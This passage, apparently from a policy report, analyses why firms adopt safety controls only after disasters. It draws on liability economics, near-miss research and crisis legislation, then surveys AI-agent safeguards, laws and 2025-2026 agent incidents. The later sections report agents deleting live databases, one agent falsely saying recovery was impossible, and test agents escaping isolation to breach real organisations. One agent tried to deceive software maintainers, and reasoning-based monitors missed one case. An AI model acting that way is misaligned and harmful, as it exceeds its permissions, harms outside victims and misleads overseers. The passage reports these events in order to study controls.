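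Insurance does not solve the problem if firms can choose whether to buy it. The person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum amount of money. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that such rules can shut out small firms that ought to be in the market, and that compulsory insurance also tends to weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is.

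According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves, with premiums that reflected each firm's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This field evidence supports Shavell's theory more strongly than any laboratory game could, because real firms changed their behavior when the law made them pay.

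Firms can also transfer a hazard to someone who cannot pay for it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of transfers of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells were especially likely to go to low-earning firms. Transferred wells produced about as much as others in later years, but their owners were less likely to plug them, and unplugged wells can leak.

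In crypto, Binance could cover its customers' losses, but Nomad could not. By Shavell's reasoning, Nomad had less incentive than Binance to build a circuit breaker.

### What people learn from rare events

The three models explain why a firm might never adopt a control, but not when it would adopt one. In the histories, firms adopted controls within days or months of a disaster. Something must change in that time, and a likely candidate is the firm's own estimate of the danger.

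If Kunreuther and Heal's two firms can each buy a control for $9 million but believe that *p* is 5%, the control seems to be worth at most $5 million and neither buys it. After a disaster at a third firm, they raise their estimate to 12%. The control now seems to be worth $9.6 million even to a firm with an unprotected neighbour, so both invest at once, although the real risk may have been 10% throughout.

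People who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if it were smaller than it is. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by clicking on two buttons to sample outcomes for as long as they liked.

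Most of the second group had stopped sampling too early. They typically looked at about seven outcomes from each button, and an event with a 10% chance of happening on each try has a 48% chance of not happening in seven. Similarly, a firm that faces a 5% risk every year has a 60% chance of getting through a decade unharmed, which would seem to show its managers that the control was unnecessary.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later confirmed the effect in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The size of the gap depended on the kind of choice. Small samples of outcomes were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when people had seen a representative set.

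Firms usually have more information than the students, who could learn the odds only by clicking buttons. Exchanges in 2018 could read about Mt. Gox as well as look at their own records, which were without incident. A written warning should work like a description of the odds, but the experiments suggest that a clean record may outweigh it. They do not test this directly, because no student received both a warning and years of profitable experience that seemed to contradict it.

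Experience can mislead even after a near-miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a troubled space mission. Everyone read about the same poor decisions, but the outcome varied. They rated a manager who escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and higher than one whose mission failed.

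In another of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover with a severe dust storm on the way. Everyone knew that driving through such a storm carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Most of those people drove on, while most of the others stopped. Knowing about the earlier escapes made the danger feel smaller, even though the stated odds were the same.

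The effect depends on how people see the near miss. Using hurricanes as an example, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people became less willing to protect themselves after hearing that a past storm had done no harm. Those who heard that it had almost caused serious damage became more willing.

Real airlines show the same pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyses the records of American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other carriers' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious harm. This finding is more relevant here than the Mars rover study because it concerns organisations with safety departments and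 a regulator watching them. Airlines are also unusually good at recording near misses, so firms in a market without such records may learn even less.

### Laws made after crises

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws public attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that only some of them change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Three Mile Island led to less policy change, because its harm was hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised, but it did lead the industry to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

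A focusing event also changes who takes part in the debate. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how interest groups mobilise after a disaster, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. The proposals often exist already, as the idea of a trading halt did before the 1987 crash.

The legal scholar John Coffee argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that the timing of reform depends on who is organised. Investors are many and scattered, while the financial industry is small, rich and permanently represented, so in ordinary years the industry wins. A crisis makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise the investors, and a law passes. Afterwards attention fades and the industry recovers its influence. Regulators carry out the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and eventually Congress trims the law itself. Coffee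 calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, a reformer who declines to legislate in a crisis will not get a better law later and will probably get none.

Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that laws made in a crisis are usually bad. She says lawmakers who want to be re-elected must be seen to act before anybody knows what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made proposals, which advocates had often designed for other problems. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. It required independent audit committees and certified internal controls, though research had found little sign that such measures improved firms' performance or prevented failed audits.

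Such laws are also hard to correct. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms from one costly requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley, and decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, ran to 848 pages and required 400 new rules. A year later, regulators had missed 104 deadlines.

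Romano thinks lawmakers will never simply wait, so she proposes instead that crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them, and that regulators be able to grant exemptions and run small experiments. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her plan, Congress would set criteria in the law and review the results after five or six years.

Stock exchanges have come close to trying this. The single-share trading halts introduced in 2010 began as a trial, and price bands later replaced them. The market-wide halts introduced in 1988, however, had no expiry date and kept outdated triggers for years. China's 2016 halts best support Romano's complaint about haste, though the authorities quickly dropped them.

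Coffee replies to Romano that Congress soon removes the flaws in reform laws, usually along with much else. The two scholars disagree about the facts, and each has chosen examples that suit the argument. Their disagreement also shows the weakness in Romano's remedy. An expiry date gives lawmakers a chance to repair a bad law, but the industry can also use it to get rid of a good one when few voters are paying attention.

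Events since 2012 have fitted Coffee's cycle fairly well. Coffee (2018) still defended Dodd-Frank as an imperfect law with important reforms. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review put the bank's managers first among the causes. It also found that the looser regime had made supervision less effective, though nobody can show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

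Coffee and Romano agree that serious financial laws come after crises. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, calls this the "crisis-legislation hypothesis" and notes that people use it both to criticise and to defend such laws. The hypothesis is easy to overstate because people remember laws that followed a crash better than laws that didn't. Some financial laws and rules do start in calm periods. New York opened its inquiry into virtual currencies six months before Mt. Gox failed, and the SEC proposed its market access rule before the flash crash. Congress also passed a financial law during the boom in 1999, though it removed a control by repealing the separation of commercial and investment banking.

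### Voters and preparedness

Lawmakers have less reason to act early if voters don't reward them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief, but had no detectable gain from spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

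The study uses real votes, so it avoids the artificiality of the laboratory, but voters may fail to reward preparedness only because they do not see it. Relief arrives as a cheque in a bad month, whereas preparedness money may go into a culvert that few residents ever notice. Politicians would still have the same incentive to favour relief, and the voters' behaviour supports Coffee's claim that preventing a financial collapse is a "political orphan", with no natural group of voters behind it.

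German voters also rewarded disaster relief. After the Elbe flooded in August 2002, the federal government sent help quickly, and an election followed within weeks. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that the response raised the governing party's share of the vote by 7 percentage points in the flooded areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election in 2005, and none remained in 2009. The study did not measure preparedness, so it confirms only the part of the American result about relief.

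Voters can behave like this without being short-sighted. In the theoretical model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), voters reason correctly but cannot easily tell useful prevention from waste or favours to contractors. A politician who spends heavily to prevent a disaster that never comes looks much like one who has wasted the money. Officials who spent money on the year-2000 computer repairs faced this difficulty in January 2000, when very little went wrong.

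## Safeguards on AI agents before the incidents of 2026: disclosures, surveys and laws

Some AI companies and a few legislatures took precautions although no AI disaster had happened. In September 2023, when few AI agents were on sale, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling models that might become dangerous. By the time of the serious agent incidents of summer 2026, most of the leading developers had such a plan, some agents asked a person to approve risky steps, and a California law was in force. But the companies had written most of these rules for themselves, and four companies had already weakened the most demanding rule.

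### Safety policies and the Seoul commitments

Companies call these plans frontier safety policies or frameworks because they cover the most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic's first version defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI adopted a framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

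*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that governments drew on those three policies to secure similar promises from other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies signed. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, assess risks before releasing a model, and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed that in extreme cases they would choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

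By November 2025, 18 months after the summit, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, had not published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025. Most of the frameworks therefore came at least seven months after the summit, but before any disaster.

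In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness.

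The frameworks also cover only some of the harms an agent can cause. They deal mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously on a dangerous scale. They would not usually cover an agent that wiped one customer's files.

### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause that it had made 29 months earlier. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external reviews, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. By 26 May the company had revised it three more times, according to Anthropic's list of versions.

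The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. It describes what remained of Anthropic's pledge as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

Kunreuther and Heal's model of interdependent security gives a reason for this. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden of pausing and still faces the danger from rivals that carry on. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms, but neither offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute says the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. In the model, a conditional promise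 can be enough, but only if each firm would want to pause once the others had and could tell whether they had.

The pledge was adopted early and then removed, like the price limit on Chicago's stock-index futures. It is less clear what harm the removal did, because Anthropic might have broken the pledge anyway when a pause became expensive. The New York brokers who agreed to stop program trading in 1989 soon resumed it.

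### What the makers of 30 agents disclosed

A company's safety policy does not show which safeguards its products have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates found with AI search tools. Each product had to meet the index's definition of an agent, be publicly available, be usable without software engineering skills and be suitable for general tasks. It also needed a large following or an important developer, such as one valued at $1 billion or more. Twelve were chat assistants, five worked mainly through a web browser or a device's screen, and 13 automated office work for businesses.

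Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, 1,350 entries in all, and a colleague checked each one. Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

| Safeguard or disclosure | Agents that documented it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reward or reporting channel for people who find security flaws | 18 |
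| Isolation from other systems | 9 |
| Limits on what the agent's tools can do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Approval before high-risk steps such as logins and payments (browser agents) | 4 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Approval before editing files or running commands (programming agents) | 3 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

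In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers showed in 2025 that they could do this to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Comet also carried out tasks without asking for approval, and the index found no published safety evaluation or outside test of it. By contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ran on an isolated virtual computer and asked for approval before steps such as a purchase.

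The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and no information was available on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a "system card", a developer's report on safety and testing, that covered the agent itself. Many other developers relied on reports about the underlying language model. Those reports leave a gap because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, as Staufer pointed out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Testing only the model can miss risks from these other parts, much as auditing only the code of KelpDAO's bridge, which was sound, could miss its unsafe setting.

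### Why missing information does not prove a missing safeguard

The counts in the index are minimums. If the documents are accurate, at least nine of the 30 agents ran in isolation, but the real number could be much higher. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales agents, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its system, but not the method or results.

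If a company doesn't disclose a safeguard, that is some evidence that it doesn't have one, but how strong the evidence is depends on the safeguard. A stop button is useless if customers don't know about it, so a maker that built one would normally mention it. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them, which is a fairly good reason to suspect that they lacked one. Missing internal test results are weaker evidence, because a company might withhold them to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself. Favourable results from an outside test would be good advertising, so their absence suggests, but doesn't prove, that many companies had none.

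Some of the counts have also changed. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns, but the paper now gives 227 and eight. Browser agents had the largest share of missing safety information in the February figures, while business agents have the largest share in the current ones. The broad finding still holds, but small differences between categories mean little.

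The index excludes agents that AI companies use only internally and agents built for a single purpose, such as legal analysis. Staufer and colleagues describe the internal agents as much more opaque than the products they studied.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its Summer 2026 index until 3 June, so its grades describe AI developers just before that summer's incidents. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded each company in the areas they knew, choosing their own weights. The institute then averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

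The publisher, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, is not neutral, and it chose both the indicators and the panel. One panellist leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Companies could earn credit for answering the publisher's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the publisher about policy, even if its agents were well protected.

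The institute's grades for safety frameworks also overlap with the study by Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI. The institute's own panel did the scoring, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The grades and the study should therefore not count as independent confirmation that the frameworks are weak.

OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Even if such testing finishes before public release, it comes too late to protect the company's own systems from an agent that its staff already use. No other company described how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better. The area that includes monitoring and control of models in internal use had the lowest grades, none above a D+. But the panel graded it together with long-term strategy and research, so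 the grades do not show how well any company monitored its agents.

### What businesses do with the controls they are sold

A business that buys an agent often decides how much to restrict it. Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of seven of the 13 office agents described guardrails that customers could set up, but no isolation. HubSpot's product required human approval by default, but customers could also set an agent to start automatically and work without approval.

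An optional control protects only the customers who turn it on. LayerZero let bridges require several verifiers, but KelpDAO and many others relied on just one. Measuring how well businesses were protected before summer 2026 would require a survey of how many limited their agents' permissions, logged the agents' actions or required approval for risky steps.

According to Staufer and colleagues, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in high adoption. The 62% includes small trials, and it does not show how many of these companies restricted, logged or approved what their agents did.

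### Laws passed without a disaster

The European Union, California and New York all passed laws on advanced AI before any AI disaster. The table lists the provisions most relevant to agents, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Passed or signed | Main requirements | Binding from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2024 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
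| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | Manage risks, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Much the same, plus registration and reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

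The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI come closest to mandating real safeguards on agents, because they require logs and a way for a person to intervene. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses credit would normally count as high-risk, while one that books travel would not. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them by 16 months, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

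FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay allows time to finish technical standards and set up national authorities. This is reasonable, since a company can't easily comply with a standard that nobody has written. But the EU had passed the control two years before the incidents of 2026 and then delayed its start until after them. Some newer duties kept earlier dates. Since 2 December 2026, systems that generate text, images, audio or video, including older ones, have had to mark their output as artificial (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That rule covers an AI system's output and does not limit what an agent can do.

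California passed its law after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. The law makes this practice mandatory. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Their frameworks must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

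Few agent failures would be large enough to report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer would probably not have to report a runaway agent that took $5,000 from each of 100,000 bank accounts, a loss of $500 million. Developers must report some near misses, including a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

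Most makers in the agent index build on somebody else's model, and SB 53 generally does not cover a company that does so without training a frontier model of its own. The law also does not specify any safeguards. A developer must follow its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, and it did not require the company to keep the pledge.

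As introduced, New York's bill would have required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such general duty and closely follows California's law. The March amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York opened registration in November 2026, and Illinois has its own law, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

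*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends this approach and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. China's stock market halts of 2016 showed that a badly designed detailed rule can do harm. Still, transparency protects people only if somebody acts on what the companies disclose, and the state laws leave the choice of safeguards to the companies. These laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

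In May 2026 a senator introduced the New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), a bill that would have a state office set minimum standards for the frameworks. It would restore part of what the amendment had removed seven weeks earlier.

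## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and what changed after them

The best-known failures of AI agents before summer 2026 were familiar accidents in which an agent deleted a company's live data. Within two weeks in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations. As far as anyone has reported, none of these failures harmed many people or threatened the market for AI, so they count here as near misses. Several of the organisations still changed their controls within days.

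### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but around 18 July it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had wrongly said this was impossible.

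Replit had not separated the database that developers experiment on from the one that real users depend on, although careful software companies had done so for decades. Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instruction, just as nothing had connected Knight Capital's $2 million limit to its orders. On 20 July, about two days after the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had started to separate the two databases automatically. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

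Nine months later, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of the car-rental software company PocketOS and the backups stored with it, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data within days.

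PocketOS lacked two ordinary controls. Its backups were in the same place as the original data, and the agent had access to a key that could delete anything, though the company had created it for a much narrower job. Railway already let customers undo deletions made through its website, but deletions ordered by a program took effect immediately. Within days, Railway added a delay to those deletions too.

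Both fixes were cheap and quick, so technical difficulty was probably not the obstacle, as at LayerZero. Replit's fix protected only its own customers. Although the Replit incident was widely reported, Railway extended its own delay only after one of its customers had lost data. Two cases can't show how common such losses are, especially since both became public only because the person affected chose to write about them.

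### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests. AI companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target and switching off the safeguards that would normally block an attack. This is safe only if the model cannot harm anything real.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in such a test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and used accounts at four other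 services.

The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards shows that its staff had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
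| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked it to the breach, told Hugging Face and began containment |

After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI's staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about. But they fixed a particular fault and restarted the tests two days later, without a control that would still work if agents found a different one. The earlier warnings had also passed without serious harm outside the company, as far as staff knew. In the study by Madsen and colleagues, airlines learned little from near misses of this sort. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

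Once the company understood what had happened, it quickly imposed strict controls on the configuration of its research systems and locked away the unreleased research model that had caused most of the damage. It accepted that the controls would slow research.

Under its longer-term plan, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test had continued because nobody thought the alert was serious enough to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of the shift at NASA before the loss of *Challenger*. Whether the rule lasts will depend on the number of false alarms, because each one interrupts somebody's research.

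OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had used this kind of monitoring for years, but mainly on the coding agents its staff used, not on research tests. If the estimate is right, OpenAI already had roughly the control it needed and was using it elsewhere. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the failure, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. Ahmadvand and colleagues' replays of bridge hacks had the same weakness.

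When OpenAI published the plan, it was still "ramping up" its monitoring, with the goal of covering every model connected to tools. It was also still developing a system to shut down tests across the whole company.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found signs the same day that models had reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

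An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the incident with the most serious effects, a model took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

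Anthropic called its review proactive, which was true in the sense that no victim had complained, but the company said it began the review because of OpenAI's incident. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's files since then. Searching them took about a day. A search prompted by another firm's incident is possible only if the first firm to fail publishes what happened.

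On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the search had missed. It had found the incident in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned 481 million records and found no other case as bad. The first known failure had gone unnoticed for about seven months. With AI agents, the time before discovery can be most of the lag between a failure and the control that follows. It rarely matters much when dating controls on stock markets or crypto, because a market crash is visible at once and most crypto thefts come to light within days.

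In September Anthropic also corrected part of its July account. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. Anthropic now thought it had trusted that reasoning too much, and that the models had disregarded evidence and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records as well as copying data.

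The correction affects which control is needed. If the problem was reckless models as well as an open connection, closing the connection is not enough, because that protects only the tests where someone remembers to do it. When Anthropic recreated one such situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst case, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. Even so, the newer models are not safe enough to run without isolation.

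Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies that had them. Anthropic had a strong interest in reassuring the public because it was aiming for a stock market listing in October at a valuation of roughly $965 billion, according to Forkast News. But it published the fourth incident and the correction, both of which made its July report look worse. It also agreed to let METR read its records and question its employees for an initial eight weeks.

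### The British tests of late July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two.

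In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations.

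The timing shows how slowly a warning can spread, even among a few organisations that work closely together. When the incident at Britain's AISI began, OpenAI's disclosure was already public, and Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests two days earlier. But Anthropic did not publish its reasons until 30 July, two days after the incident ended. AISI might have kept the internet connection open even if it had known, because it wanted to test models under realistic conditions.

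### Pauses, monitors and rules for outside testers

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused for several weeks the riskier exercises it uses to train unreleased models. It added controls during the pause. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk exercises were still awaiting human review.

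Before the incidents, Anthropic relied mainly on a single layer of protection, the setup of each test, and generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterward. It then added a real-time monitor. If a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

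- Run the test in isolation, with no internet access by default, and check this before every test.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because models facing an impossible one are more likely to go out of bounds.
- Tell the model which systems and actions are off limits.
- Watch the test as it runs, and stop it if the model breaks those limits.

No law requires any of this, but Anthropic can enforce the rules because a tester that refuses them can lose access to the models. The rules do not cover ordinary customers, whose agents run with safeguards that are not used in the tests.

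When Anthropic checked its new monitors against the incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Newer monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which involved the behaviour that worried the company most. This negative result is useful because it comes from a firm testing its own product. It is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate, since the monitoring in question there also relies partly on a model's reasoning.

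AISI announced similar changes on 4 August. It was introducing real-time monitoring, building finer controls on network access and adding checks that tasks can be solved. From then on, staff would have to justify each decision to give an agent internet access. AISI did not say in the announcement when the new systems would be ready.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) in a risk report that cited the incidents. The company said that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating, "very low", and that the change reflected uncertainty. The learning experiments would lead us to expect a firm to raise its estimate of a risk after an incident, and this is a rare written record of one doing so.

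By 1 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### The October decision on internet access

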